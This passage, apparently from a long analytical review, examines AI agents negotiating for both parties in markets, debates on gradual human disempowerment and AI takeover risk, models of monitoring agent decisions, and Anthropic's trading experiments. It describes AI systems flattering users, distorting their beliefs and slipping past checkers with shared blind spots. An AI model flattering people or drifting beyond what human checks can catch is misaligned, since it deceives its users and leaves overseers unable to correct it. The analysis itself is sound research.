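This argument assumes that agents' updates depend more on their success with other agents than on the satisfaction of the people they represent. Adaptation could work in people's favour if developers rewarded agents for deals that users still endorsed a year later. Quick ratings are a poor substitute for that later judgment. Sharma, McCain and colleagues found that users of the chatbot Claude gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to the kinds of conversation that risked distorting their beliefs, values or actions.

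**5. Outcomes drift while every agent obeys.** The warning from Kulveit and colleagues about obedient AI applies here. Suppose landlords and tenants would all like a day to think, but each has told their agent not to lose a good match. Agents that close a deal within an hour take matches from those that wait a day, so the others speed up. Soon a deal takes a minute, and nobody has the time they wanted even though every agent has followed its instructions.

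People get into such races without AI, for example when employers make job offers that expire overnight. Agents would make the race faster and remove the clerk who might have objected. The step also assumes that the people affected can't agree on a remedy, but Krier's case for personal advocate agents directly contradicts that assumption. If agents make it almost effortless to form coalitions, thousands of tenants and landlords could settle on a 24-hour rule in an afternoon, provided that someone notices the race and everyone has a way to make the agreement binding. This last step has the weakest support of the five, because Kulveit and colleagues give good reasons why coordination could fail but don't show that it would fail nearly everywhere.

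Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that the paper describes feedback that deepens the loss of influence but omits feedback that would slow it, so people seem passive. Historically, people have resisted new technology. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters recently went on strike for rules on AI. Jedlička also expects the European Union, China and the United States to adopt AI at different speeds, which would make a single worldwide loss of control less likely.

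The criticism goes a little too far, because Kulveit and colleagues discuss countermeasures and why these might backfire. They also expect adoption to be uneven, and fear that countries that hold back will end up weaker than those that don't. Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. Their history gives good reason to expect that people will resist agents, but much less reason to expect that they would succeed.

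### Messages, norms and votes

In a market, people can use the price as at least a rough check on the result, but friendship and politics have no check that simple. One person's agent could write a birthday message, and the recipient's agent could decide whether it was worth showing and then draft the thanks. Two friends might keep in touch this way for years while writing and reading almost nothing themselves. If they valued each other's attention, they would have lost it even if both agents worked flawlessly.

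Something like the first half of this exchange already happens. Sharma, McCain and colleagues used an automated, privacy-preserving tool to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude for ones that could give users false beliefs, replace their own value judgments, or lead them to act against their values. Fewer than one in a thousand conversations were severe cases, although the rates were higher for subjects such as relationships. In one group of conversations, users repeatedly asked for complete romantic messages, apparently sent them with little or no change, and came back for the next one. Some people who sent AI-drafted messages later regretted it and felt that the words were not theirs.

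The share of user-rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers could not establish why. Two of the study's four authors also wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, and they think their findings may show an early stage of the process it describes. The evidence for the connection is thin. Chat logs seldom show what a user did next, and these users still pressed "send" themselves. The data also don't cover exchanges in which both sides have delegated to agents.

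Delegating choices to AI could gradually change what people consider normal. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno, 2026) describes a loop in which models learn from records of human behaviour, people act on the models' advice, and their actions enter the records used to train the next models. Removing machine-written text from the training data would not break the loop, because the human choices in the data would already have changed. The paper cites experiments in which AI help improved individual stories or ideas but made different people's work more alike. Nobody has yet studied the full loop, and the paper stresses that evidence of real delegation, in which people act on an AI's answer with little checking, is still uneven. A variety of models, or models that adapt to each user, might weaken the effect.

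If the loop exists, it undermines a check on several of the five steps, because people judge results partly by what everyone around them accepts. After ten years of leases that all had exit fees, the tenant may approve one without considering it. Her approval would then be weak evidence that the fee serves her. *Memetic Capture* (2026) treats culture as the entry point of the whole process because culture is where people form the values they use to govern the economy and the state.

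But custom has always shaped what people want, as Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge. A change in preferences is a loss of control only when people no longer encounter the alternatives or can no longer choose them. For example, a tenant who has lived with both kinds of lease and prefers the one with the exit fee has not lost control.

Political messages could also pass through agents at both ends, with a citizen's agent writing to a representative whose own agent sorts and summarises the letters and drafts the replies. David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, said in an August 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin that he expects politicians to become "passthroughs" for AI systems. He thinks voters may at first feel better represented. He worries more that competition will constrain every party in the same way, so that people who repeatedly vote for human oversight never get it.

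*How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on liability for AI agents, is more confident and expects people to keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Kulveit and colleagues agree that these formal rights may survive, but doubt that they will keep influencing what governments do. They also warn that fixing one part of society can strain another. For example, a state that taxed AI profits and paid everyone an income would solve an economic problem, but its citizens would then rely on a government that no longer needed their taxes.

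### Reliance is not yet loss of influence

People already rely on many things they don't understand. Kulveit and colleagues themselves note that a customer can buy coffee without knowing anything about the farmers, scientists and shippers behind it. Sharma, McCain and colleagues similarly say that someone who can use GPS but can't navigate by the stars hasn't lost any power. On this reasoning, the third step of the route shows little by itself.

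However, the coffee trade has people at every link, who have needs and can object, whereas a chain of agents might have no people in it. This difference matters more if people are no longer workers and buyers than if they only stop negotiating.

Sienicki and Sienicki set a more demanding test, under which people are permanently disempowered only if every realistic way of restoring human influence disappears. Delegation doesn't meet that test while people keep decision rights that work, can replace the systems they use, and have institutions able to revise the arrangement. Oversight could therefore be ineffective today and recover next year. If no tenant in a city could follow what the agents were doing, but the council could still order the agents out of the rental market within a month, the city would have a serious problem but also a way to fix it.

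The researcher Tom Davidson argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which he describes as rough notes, that if AI is aligned, letting it make decisions could increase people's effective control, and refusing could be a grave mistake. He writes that people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent.

In a comment on the notes, Kulveit replied that Davidson needed to say whom the AI is aligned to. If a government's AI serves the state as an institution, the officials in charge may end up merely approving its decisions. If it serves the president personally, a republic turns into a dictatorship. The tenant's case is easier because her agent has one principal, and a faithful agent may well get her a better lease than she could alone. Kulveit (2025), in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*, accepts that such agents would help at the margin but doubts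 they would solve the problem.

### Everyone, or everyone except a few?

Davidson's main objection is that he doubts everyone would lose power, though he agrees that AI could concentrate it dramatically. He writes that there are coherent scenarios in which all humans lose power even though developers have solved the technical problem of alignment. But he guesses that these are ten times less likely than an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

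First, if AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. If they do, cheap copying may push those wages down to the cost of running the systems, and governments can tax whatever is left. People with money would also remain the main customers for culture, so culture would still have to appeal to them. Lastly, only a few dozen people lead the most important states and AI companies. Davidson asks why they would compete so recklessly that they lost control themselves if they had truthful AI advisers to warn them.

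Kulveit answered that the argument still works if "aligned" means that an AI does what its developer wants and approves, and resolves conflicts in a way that isn't egregiously bad. He said it fails if the word means something far stronger, such as carrying out the considered wishes of all humanity. He added that ownership is only as secure as the state that enforces it. A further reply, posted on his behalf, pointed out that people who lose their savings can go back to work, but only while someone will pay for their labour.

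People can also keep nominal ownership of something but lose control over it. Kulveit noted that Britain's tax authority still collects revenue in the King's name, but the King has almost no say in how the money is raised or spent. Another commenter objected that the British monarchy's loss of power looked more like a violent takeover than a gradual slide, since Charles I was executed and James II was deposed. This is a good objection. Duvenaud's example of English aristocrats, who owned the land but largely missed out on the new wealth of the Industrial Revolution, fits the argument better. But by his own account they ended up only a little poorer in absolute terms, so the example supports at most the relative version of the argument.

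Duvenaud admitted to Wiblin that he has no "slam-dunk story" for why people could not go on collecting a small share of the machines' wealth forever. He still sees a 70–80% chance that much of what humanity values will be destroyed by 2100. He thinks the most likely path is that gradual disempowerment goes some way and then alignment fails, or a faster takeover happens. His view is closer to Davidson's than the dispute suggests, because both regard misaligned AI as a leading danger.

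Another of the paper's authors replied that leaders might knowingly accept a bad bargain, in which they enjoy a century of wealth and power and then let their AI do as it pleases. Every leader who took that deal would put pressure on the others. This author worries more that safe AI will perform so much worse than unsafe AI that competitors won't use it, even if someone has invented it. Davidson would count that as misalignment, so part of the disagreement is about what the word covers.

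Davidson also tried to make the strongest case that people could be disempowered even if alignment were solved, and found it more convincing than he had expected. In his scenario, customers prefer AI that flatters them, companies sell it and come to believe in it themselves, and no truthful system is left to warn anyone. He still doubted that the incentives against honesty would be strong enough to prevent every warning.

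He also sees less need to act early, because a slow process gives people time to understand it and respond. Christiano had described why the extra time might not help, since there may be no single moment when people agree that things have gone wrong, and for a while they really will be getting richer.

It makes little difference to the tenant whether everyone loses influence or a few thousand people keep it, but the distinction matters for the shared-risk answer, which puts landlords and tenants in the same position. If Davidson is right, the owners of the leading AI companies and the richest people would keep their influence. Universal adoption would then replace the old exclusion problem with a new one, in which everyone has an agent but only a few people can influence the terms on which agents deal.

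## Economic models of markets where agents act for both sides

Davidson and Kulveit argued over who would keep power in an economy run by AI. Most economists who write about agents ask the narrower question of whether buyers and sellers get better deals when software searches and bargains for both of them. Their models show which assumptions lead to which results, but they have measured very little because hardly any market has agents on both sides yet.

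### Why cheaper trade should help

Like Krier's case for personal agents, the economists' hopeful case rests on lower transaction costs. Shahidi and colleagues start from Ronald Coase, who argued in 1937 that these costs shape how people organise business. Much of the cost is human labour, which an agent could replace very cheaply. Suppose a tenant would gain $200 a year from a better lease but would need three free days to find it, so she stays where she is. If an agent can do the search for $5, she moves, and the landlord with the empty apartment gains too.

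The gain from using an agent should be largest where one side trades far more often than the other. A landlord signs leases often and a tenant only every few years, but an agent that draws on millions of past deals could give the tenant the experience she lacks. An agent can also be more patient. In bargaining models, both sides usually want to finish because their time is scarce. An agent needs only computing power, so it can run many negotiations at once and start them a year before the tenant wants to move. Firms that profit from their customers' mistakes, such as choosing the wrong phone contract, would lose that income.

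Agents could also make better matching methods practical. In one method, called deferred acceptance, each tenant applies to her first choice, and each landlord holds the best application so far and rejects the rest. Rejected tenants apply to their next choice, and this repeats until every tenant either has a place or has run out of choices. In the final matching, no tenant and landlord would both prefer each other to the matches they have. Everyone must rank a long list of options, which few people have the patience to do. Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to work out these rankings from each person's description, in ordinary words, of what they want.

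Platforms might lose power too. Property sites and online marketplaces earn fees partly because they bring the two sides together in a standard format, and agents that can find and question each other directly need that service less. But platforms also vet sellers and settle disputes, and they can slow down or block outside agents. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish an agent that users bring from a "bowling-shoe" agent, which the platform lends them. The platform's own agent has better access to its data, but may steer users towards whatever earns the platform money.

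*Delegation Rights* (2026) illustrates this conflict with numbers for an online shopping market, scaled to $50 billion a year. Giving users control over their agents' access produces $0.52 billion a year more welfare than giving platforms control. A third arrangement, certified delegation, adds another $2.80 billion. Certification therefore matters more in this example than whether users or platforms control access, but the figures depend on the chosen parameters and don't estimate any real market.

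Lucier, Immorlica and colleagues (2026), in *Consumer Search and Social Learning in Agentic Markets*, work out mathematically what cheaper search does over time. Customers arrive one after another, looking for a caterer, say. Each pays to check whether a caterer suits her, and the results guide later customers. In the simplest case, where a single check settles the matter, a customer will check a caterer only if

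*V* − *P* − *c*/*π* > 0

where *V* is what a suitable caterer is worth to her, *P* is the price, *c* is the cost of a check and *π* is her estimate of the chance that the caterer suits her. If *V* − *P* is $300 and a check takes $60 worth of phone calls, she ignores every caterer with less than a 20% chance. If an agent can check for $6, the cut-off falls to 2%. Caterers who had bad luck with their first few customers then keep getting checked, so the market finds out how good they are. Lucier and colleagues prove that cheaper checks of the same depth improve learning and leave consumers better off in the long run.

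Deeper checks can hurt customers. An agent might ask about a rare allergy that nobody would have phoned about. If the platform records only that the caterer failed the check, later customers can't tell whether the caterer couldn't handle the allergy or is always booked up. They may rule out a caterer who would have suited most of them, and once nobody checks that caterer, no new evidence can correct the mistake. Lucier and colleagues show that the problem disappears in one version of the model if the platform records the answer to each question. Deeper checks can also weaken price competition enough to leave consumers worse off.

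### Congestion, and agents that cancel each other out

The caterers in this model never sell out, so one customer's search doesn't interfere with another's. Tenants, however, compete for a limited number of apartments. Suppose 1,000 tenants want 500 apartments. If each tenant applies to six by hand, the average landlord gets 12 applications. If each tenant's agent applies to 300, the average landlord gets 600, and 500 tenants still don't get an apartment.

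Some tenants might end up in apartments that suit them better, but only if landlords can tell who wants to live there. Applications were some evidence of interest when they took an evening to write, but they are almost none when an agent can write them in a second.

Online job markets already show signs of this loss. In *Making Talk Cheap* (2025), Galdin and Silbert used data from before and after the arrival of AI writing tools to simulate a market in which written applications carry no information. Employers in the simulation hired high-ability freelancers 19% less often and the least able fifth of workers 14% more often.

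Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied what happened when a freelance platform gave some workers a tool for writing cover letters. The correlation between a well-tailored letter and a callback fell by 52%, and employers turned to work histories instead. So markets can adapt, but in ways that put newcomers at a disadvantage. If landlords responded the same way, they would rely more on rental history, which a student or an immigrant may not have.

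Limits on applications could help. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026), a study of freight markets, cites earlier research in which limiting or redirecting applications restored the lost welfare, but also a simulated marketplace in which well-meant rules made things worse. Shahidi and colleagues expect platforms to bring back some cost, for instance by charging for each post. A fee per application would fall hardest on poor tenants and work like a new gate tax. A cap of ten applications per person would avoid this, but the platform would have to make sure that nobody ran several agents under different names.

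The benefits of using agents can also cancel out. As buyers' agents get better at comparing prices, sellers may make their prices harder to compare, so that a better agent only lets buyers compare prices as well as they did before. If more computing power makes an agent bargain better, both sides have a reason to pay for more. A tenant and a landlord who each spend $50 on this may agree on the same rent as before and be $100 poorer between them.

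Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, describe a more damaging race. A principal often benefits from sending a negotiator who is less eager for a deal than the principal is. Human negotiators have their own temperaments, but a principal could in theory give an AI agent any preferences. If both sides choose tough agents, they may destroy the gains they were bargaining over.

Suppose a tenant would pay up to $2,500 a month and a landlord would accept as little as $2,200. If both tell their agents the truth, the agents split the difference at $2,350, and each side gains $150. But the tenant could tell her agent to refuse anything above $2,300, and the landlord could tell his to refuse anything below $2,400.

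| | Landlord truthful | Landlord tough |
|---|---|---|
| **Tenant truthful** | Each gains $150 | Tenant gains $50, landlord $250 |
| **Tenant tough** | Tenant gains $250, landlord $50 | No lease, nobody gains |

A tough agent gains more than a truthful one when its opponent is truthful, but gains nothing when its opponent is also tough. If neither side can see the other's instructions, the only equilibrium in which both use the same strategy is for each to choose a tough agent two-thirds of the time. Four in nine negotiations then fail, even though every agent follows its instructions and a lease would have suited both sides. The average gain drops from $150 to about $83.

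People also bluff, but agents may be able to avoid the problem in a way that people can't. Hadfield and Koh cite research on programs that can read each other's code before they act. Such a program can commit to cooperating only with programs that will do the same, which makes cooperation stable even in a single encounter. This would help prevent bluffing only if both principals agreed to let the other side inspect their agents.

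### When an agent's choices don't reveal what its principal wants

Economists' confidence in markets rests partly on the first welfare theorem. Under certain conditions, a competitive market reaches an outcome that is Pareto efficient, meaning nobody could be made better off without making someone else worse off. This is a modest standard, since an outcome can meet it even if one person owns nearly everything.

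To prove this, suppose another possible outcome would make one tenant better off and nobody worse off. Her part of it must cost more than she could afford, or she would have chosen it already. Nobody else's part can cost less than what they have now, or they could have bought something better within their budget. So the new outcome costs more in total at current prices. But competitive producers already supply the most valuable output possible at those prices, so no such outcome can exist.

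The step "she would have chosen it already" can fail when an agent chooses for her. Hadfield and Koh argue that nobody can specify a person's preferences completely enough to guarantee that an agent chooses as she would. The tenant may therefore get the wrong apartment at the going rent, and if many agents make mistakes, rents may stop reflecting what people want.

The damage to prices disappears if each buyer is a small part of the market and the agents' errors are independent and average out to zero. Suppose 10,000 agents each misjudge the value of a balcony to their user, typically by $200 a year. If the errors are independent, the average across the market will be off by only about $2. If all the agents are copies of one model that overrates balconies by $100, the average will be off by $100, and builders will add too many balconies. Near-universal adoption makes such shared errors more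 likely if most people use the same few models. But Hadfield and Koh cite an economic model in which distorted choices lower prices so much that consumers gain overall.

Perrier (2026), in *Post-AGI Economies*, restates the theorem for an economy in which AI systems may act as delegates. He keeps the usual conditions, including that everyone takes prices as given and that something money can buy could always make each of them a little better off. He also requires a decision before trading starts about whose welfare counts, since some people think AI systems might one day have welfare of their own. Four more conditions matter for ordinary deals.

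| Added condition | How a lease could break it |
|---|---|
| Any right that affects people's welfare has a price, an owner or legal protection | The tenant loses the chance to speak to a person, and nothing makes up for it |
| Each agent serves its principal's welfare, or charges and rules correct it until its choices match what the principal would want | A developer rewards quick deals, so the agent accepts a high exit fee |
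| Nobody manipulates other people's beliefs or wishes without compensation or regulation | A landlord's chatbot persuades tenants that high exit fees are normal |
| Quality, origin, liability and alignment all enter into the price or the rules | Real and faked inspection reports look alike, so good and bad apartments fetch the same rent |

If all the conditions hold, the old proof works again. If any of them fails, the market may still be efficient, but the theorem no longer guarantees it.

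Perrier also derives a limit on how much worse off an imperfect agent can leave its principal. Among the options a principal can afford, the agent's choice can be worse than the best one by at most twice the largest gap between the agent's score for an option and its true value to her. If the agent's scores are never off by more than $50 a month, it might score a lease worth $500 to her at $450 and one worth $401 at $451, and so pick the second. She loses $99, which is within the limit of $100. This limit is reassuring if someone can measure the gap. But *Welfare-Opaque Income* (2026), a paper on taxation, models a user's welfare as depending on the agent's action, the user's preferences and the available alternatives together, so a record of the action alone would not be enough to measure it.

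Two assumptions limit how far Perrier's theorem applies to the tenant. The first is that everyone takes prices as given, but agents that haggle over rent are trying to change the price. The second is that laws and institutions stay the same across the outcomes being compared, so a city's leases could count as efficient under the theorem even if a cap on exit fees would have made every tenant and landlord better off. The theorem therefore leaves out steering at the level of the whole system, which matters most to the shared-risk answer.

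### Checking as the scarce resource

In Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, the limit on what AI can achieve is the human capacity to check it. ("AGI" stands for artificial general intelligence.) They compare two costs for every task. Automation gets cheaper as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost of a human check is

*w* × *t* / *S*

where *w* is the checker's wage, *t* is the time before anyone can know whether the decision was right, and *S* is the checker's experience. A programmer learns within seconds whether code runs, but a tenant may not find out for a year that an exit fee was a mistake. The delay counts in full because someone remains responsible for the outcome until then. Experience shortens a check but also raises the wage, so an expert who works twice as fast for three times the pay costs half as much again.

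A task is safe to automate when the agent is cheaper than a person and checking its work costs less than the principal is willing to spend. When the agent is cheap but checking its work is too expensive, the task falls into what Catalini and colleagues call the "runaway risk zone", where firms have a reason to use agents anyway.

Suppose a property company screens applicants, and a wrong rejection costs the applicant $5,000. A careful employee costs $40 in time per application and makes no mistakes. An agent costs $1 per application and wrongly rejects one applicant in a hundred, so it does an average of $50 of harm per application. A full check of the agent's decision costs $30 and catches every error. Complaints and lawsuits make the company pay for only a tenth of the harm.

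| Who decides | Cost to the company | Cost to everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Employee | $40 | $40 |
| Agent with a full check | $31 | $31 |
| Agent without a check | $6 | $51 |

The company saves $25 per application by skipping the check, although this is the worst of the three options for everyone combined. It would start checking only if it had to bear more than 60% of the harm. Catalini and colleagues therefore favour strict liability and compulsory insurance, which make firms pay for the harm. They also note that one firm's checks produce tools and knowledge that others can use, so each firm checks less than would be best for all. Competition also pushes firms to check less, as the argument about human review suggested.

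The tenant has better incentives because she is the one harmed by a bad lease. If she doesn't check her agent, she probably expects checking to take more time than it saves. The liability problem therefore arises mainly when agents make decisions about other people.

Catalini and colleagues expect checking agents' work to get harder over time. People become experts by doing routine work, and agents are taking over that work. When the remaining experts correct an agent, their corrections become training data that helps automate their jobs. Firms could respond by paying people to practise on realistic simulations and building tools that make an agent's behaviour easier to understand.

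All this is theory, and much of it depends on the assumption that human experience limits how much can be checked. This limit disappears where an answer is easy to check by other means, and Catalini and colleagues give mathematical proofs and protein folding as examples. In a lease, a simple program can confirm that the exit fee is no more than one month's rent, but it is much harder to confirm whether the rent was fair.

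### Two hundred decisions a day

Suppose a landlord's agent makes 200 decisions a day about which enquiries to answer, which applicants to prefer and which repairs to order. One decision in a hundred is bad, and the landlord has time to check ten a day, which he picks at random.

He checks 5% of the decisions, so he catches about one bad decision in twenty. In a 30-day month, the agent makes 6,000 decisions, 60 of them bad. He catches about three and misses about 57, so his checks do very little to stop mistakes.

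These checks are a good way to find out whether the agent makes mistakes. A random decision has a 0.99 chance of being fine, so the chance that all 300 checks in a month turn up nothing is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, which gives him about a 95% chance of finding at least one bad decision. Once he finds one, he can look for others like it, change his instructions or switch to another agent.

More decisions would make it harder to catch individual errors, but not to detect that the agent has a problem. If the agent made 2,000 decisions a day at the same error rate, he would catch only one bad decision in 200, but 300 random checks would still have a 95% chance of revealing a problem. So a rising volume of decisions doesn't by itself stop people from monitoring their agents, although the shared-risk answer sometimes assumes it does. It does mean that most errors take effect before anyone sees them.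 For decisions he can't reverse, he would do better to check the most expensive ones in advance and use the remaining time for random checks.

All of this assumes that he can recognize a bad decision, and often he can't. If the agent turned down an applicant who would have paid on time for ten years, the file shows only a polite rejection with a plausible reason.

| Share of bad decisions he recognises | Bad decisions he finds in a month, out of 60 | Chance of finding at least one |
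|---|---|---|
| All | 3 | 95% |
| One in five | 0.6 | 45% |
| None | 0 | 0% |

If he recognises one in five errors, he needs about five months of checks to reach the same 95%. If he recognises none, he could read all 6,000 decisions and learn nothing. A month in which he finds no errors suggests an error rate below about 1% if he recognises every error, but is compatible with a rate of up to about 5% if he recognises one in five. If he also wrongly objects to 5% of the good decisions, he will raise about 15 false alarms a month and find less than one real error. Experimenters have tested whether people notice worse deals by having agents trade for them.

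A second agent could check all 200 decisions each day. Suppose it catches 90% of the bad ones and wrongly flags 2% of the good ones. In a month it flags 54 bad decisions and about 119 good ones, for a total of roughly six flags a day. The landlord has time to look at all of them, and nearly a third are real errors, compared with one in a hundred when he picked decisions at random. Six bad decisions a month get past the second agent, compared with 57 before. The landlord still has to recognise the real errors among the flags, but the second agent can make this easier by giving reasons for each one.

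These figures depend on the two agents making different mistakes. Suppose half of the first agent's 60 bad decisions come from a bias that the second agent shares, such as underrating applicants who write in broken English. The second agent then misses all 30 of those and catches 27 of the other 30, so 33 get through. The landlord regularly sees errors being caught and has no reason to suspect that others are missed. Catalini and colleagues warn about this false confidence. In their model, AI checks lower the measured cost of checking, while shared blind spots let the agents drift further from what people want. They assume the effect is large and don't estimate it.

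The landlord can reduce the risk by choosing a checker from a different developer and by continuing to check some unflagged decisions himself. Checking five a day would give him a 54% chance each month of finding one of the shared errors, again if he can recognise it. He could also plant bad decisions to see whether the second agent catches them, but this would test only for kinds of error he already knows about.

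A landlord could learn much more by pooling his checks with other people's. If 1,000 landlords who use the same agent each report one random check a day, they have 30,000 checks after a month. Those would include about 300 bad decisions at an error rate of 1% and 450 at a rate of 1.5%, a difference too large to be chance. One landlord with 300 checks would expect 3 bad decisions at the lower rate and 4.5 at the higher, and couldn't tell which rate his agent had. Krier's argument that users will abandon bad agents looks more plausible if someone collects and publishes such reports than if each user has to judge alone.

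Pooling does not help find errors that no landlord can recognise. To find those, someone has to compare outcomes, for example by accepting a few randomly chosen applicants the agent would have rejected and seeing how they turn out as tenants. This takes a year or more and costs money when the agent was right, and no landlord has much reason to pay for evidence that the others can use.

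## Experiments with people whose agents traded for them

Random checks can't expose errors that a principal doesn't recognise, so their value depends heavily on how well people can judge the deals their agents make. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tested this in December 2025 by having AI agents buy and sell real belongings for 69 of its employees. It published the results as *Project Deal* in April 2026.

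### An office market in four versions

Each volunteer spent less than ten minutes telling Claude what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate. Anthropic turned the answers into instructions for that person's agent and gave everyone a budget of $100. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals in Slack, the company's messaging system. Once trading began, the volunteers could not intervene, and the agents did not ask them to approve anything. Afterwards, the volunteers met and handed over the goods.

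Four versions of the market ran side by side. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, one of the most capable models at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest model, instead. Only one of the all-Opus markets led to real exchanges, and nobody learned which one until after a survey about all four. Because the weaker agents were assigned at random, shrewder people choosing the better model can't explain the results.

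In the market that counted, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, with more than 500 items on offer. Most volunteers said they would do it again, and 46% said they would pay for such a service. Everyone had an agent, so nobody was at a disadvantage for lacking one, but in the mixed markets it mattered which agent a person had.

| Measure | Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | Probability of a gap this large if the models were equal |
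|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sells | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
| Price received for the same item | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price paid for the same item | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |

The median price was $12 and the mean about $20, so a couple of dollars is a noticeable share of a typical sale. One seller's broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. But the agents chose their own deals, and Anthropic notes that if Opus also found better opportunities, the price figures might overstate its effect.

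In the real market, the average person took part in between five and six deals as buyer or seller. At about $2.50 a deal, the weaker agent would have cost its user less than $15. We can't tell from the experiment whether the gap would grow or shrink if a year's rent were at stake. The participants had also volunteered, worked for the company that made the agents, and were trading with colleagues, which probably made them gentler than strangers would be. Anthropic says it didn't make the market especially competitive.

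### Whether people noticed the weaker agent

In the survey, people rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). Deals made by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and those made by Haiku agents averaged 4.06. People with Opus agents rated their satisfaction with their deals 0.22 points higher on another seven-point scale, but this difference was not statistically significant.

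Participants also ranked what they had bought and sold in each of the four markets. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked their Opus results higher and 11 ranked their Haiku results higher. Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker model didn't seem to notice their disadvantage.

The ranking is weak evidence for that conclusion. If all 28 people had ranked the two markets by tossing a coin, a split at least as uneven as 17 to 11 would still have come up about 35% of the time. So the result is compatible with nobody noticing a difference, but also with many people noticing one. To reach the usual threshold for significance, at least 20 of the 28 would have had to prefer the Opus results. Even if 70% of all users would prefer them, a sample of 28 would reach 20 only about half the time.

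The average fairness score may also be misleading, because it could stay near 4 even if people had spotted every lopsided deal. This could happen if the scale ran from favoring the buyer to favoring the seller, since ratings of deals where an Opus agent paid too little would offset ratings of deals where one charged too much.

A person could also have good reasons to rank the Haiku results higher. Someone who got a book they had wanted for years might not care that they paid $3 too much for it. In that case, the ranking reflects what the person values rather than a failure to follow the agent.

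Still, the participants were in some ways better placed to judge than an ordinary user, because they saw the results of all four markets. The tenant sees only one lease and cannot know what a better agent would have got for her. But nobody had told the participants that the models differed, so they had no reason to look for a gap.

Anthropic could measure the price gap because it had data on 782 completed deals, many for the same items. One user with a handful of deals could hardly detect a difference of a few dollars, which is another reason to pool records.

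### Control over limits and control over style

Participants could steer their agents only through the opening interview. Some asked for friendly bargaining, and one told Claude to "negotiate hard and lowball at first." Anthropic had Claude read the interviews and identify the people who had asked for aggressive tactics.

Aggressive sellers got about $6 more for the items they sold. But they had also set asking prices about $26 higher on average, and once Anthropic accounted for this, the advantage fell to around $1 and was no longer statistically significant. Their items were not significantly more likely to sell either. Aggressive buyers paid $0.56 more than others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

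The agents did follow their instructions. One participant asked for "an exasperated cowboy down on his luck," and his agent tipped its hat and wiped away tears throughout the negotiation over the folding bike. People could change how their agents talked, but this made no detectable difference to what the agents got for them.

Unlike an instruction about style, a limit such as an asking price, a lowest acceptable price or a spending cap rules out some deals whatever tone the agent takes. If the pattern holds elsewhere, the tenant should use her few minutes of instruction to set the highest rent and exit fee she would accept, rather than ask for a tough negotiator.

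However, Anthropic did not assign the asking prices at random. People with better bikes ask for and get more money, so some of the link between asking prices and sale prices must come from differences in the goods. A proper test would give agents different limits for the same item. It would also have to count failed deals, since a tenant who refuses every exit fee may end up without an apartment.

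Other experiments suggest that instructions can matter a lot when people put more work into them. Imas, Lee and Misra, in *Agentic Interactions* (2026), asked people to write a "strategic playbook" for agents that would negotiate over a used Toyota Camry. The seller could trade the car in elsewhere for $18,000 and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, so there was $4,000 to divide. Everyone wrote instructions for both roles, could test them in simulations as often as they liked, and earned a bigger bonus if their agents did well.

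The agents' results varied at least as much as those of people who bargained over the same car themselves. The content of the instructions accounted for about 63% of the variation. Characteristics of the people who wrote them, such as gender and personality, accounted for about 17%, although the agents had no information about these. Imas and colleagues call the ability to instruct an agent well "machine fluency" and warn that it could become a new source of inequality. Giving everyone the same agent would not remove that inequality.

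They also found that better models made little difference, the opposite of Anthropic's result. Differences between the tasks may explain some of this. In the car negotiation, agents bargained over one item with an assigned partner, while the office agents had to find partners for hundreds of items. A playbook can also include opening offers, walk-away points and tone, so the 63% doesn't separate the effect of limits from the effect of tone.

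Some evidence suggests that style matters by itself. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) describes an international competition in which people wrote and refined prompts for negotiating agents. Vaccaro, one of the researchers, told MIT Sloan that cold or ruthless agents tended to do worse and that warmth helped. The participants had first practised by having their agents bargain over a used lamp. A principal may learn which style works by experimenting, which a ten-minute interview doesn't allow.

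### What an agent learns from a short chat

An agent can follow its user's limits and wishes only if it has them right. In *Project Deal*, one agent bought its user a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. The purchase suited his tastes, but asking him first would have prevented it.

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (September 2026), a more controlled sequel, measured how much agents learn from a short conversation. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and talked to Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read. Their agents then traded the books. Each person also ranked ten books so that Anthropic could compare that ranking with the agent's.

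The agent ranked pairs of books in the same order as its user 61% of the time. Ten books make 45 pairs, so the agent got about 27 right, while guessing would have got 22 or 23. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for such a short chat, but an agent that understood a tenant's priorities no better would often trade away the wrong thing.

Anthropic found that the agents traded well and that the market fell short mostly because the agents lacked information about the people they traded for. It also reran each trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. As in *Project Deal*, the model affected negotiation results more than the instructions did. The repeated result makes the earlier finding more credible, but the sequel, like the first study, relied on Anthropic's staff and models.

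The lack of information should be easier to fix than an inability to bargain. A longer interview might help, and so might asking the user a question before an expensive purchase. But each question takes the user's time, and saving time is a major reason to use an agent.

### Letting people step in

Neither of Anthropic's markets shows how people would have done if they had bargained for themselves or been able to intervene. *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to showing this. The researchers put 243 people into groups of three to trade coloured chips. Each chip was worth a different amount to each player, and players knew only their own values. On each turn, one player offered a swap, such as seven red chips for three green ones, and the other two accepted or declined. Because the researchers had assigned the values, they could calculate the largest total gain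 each group could have made.

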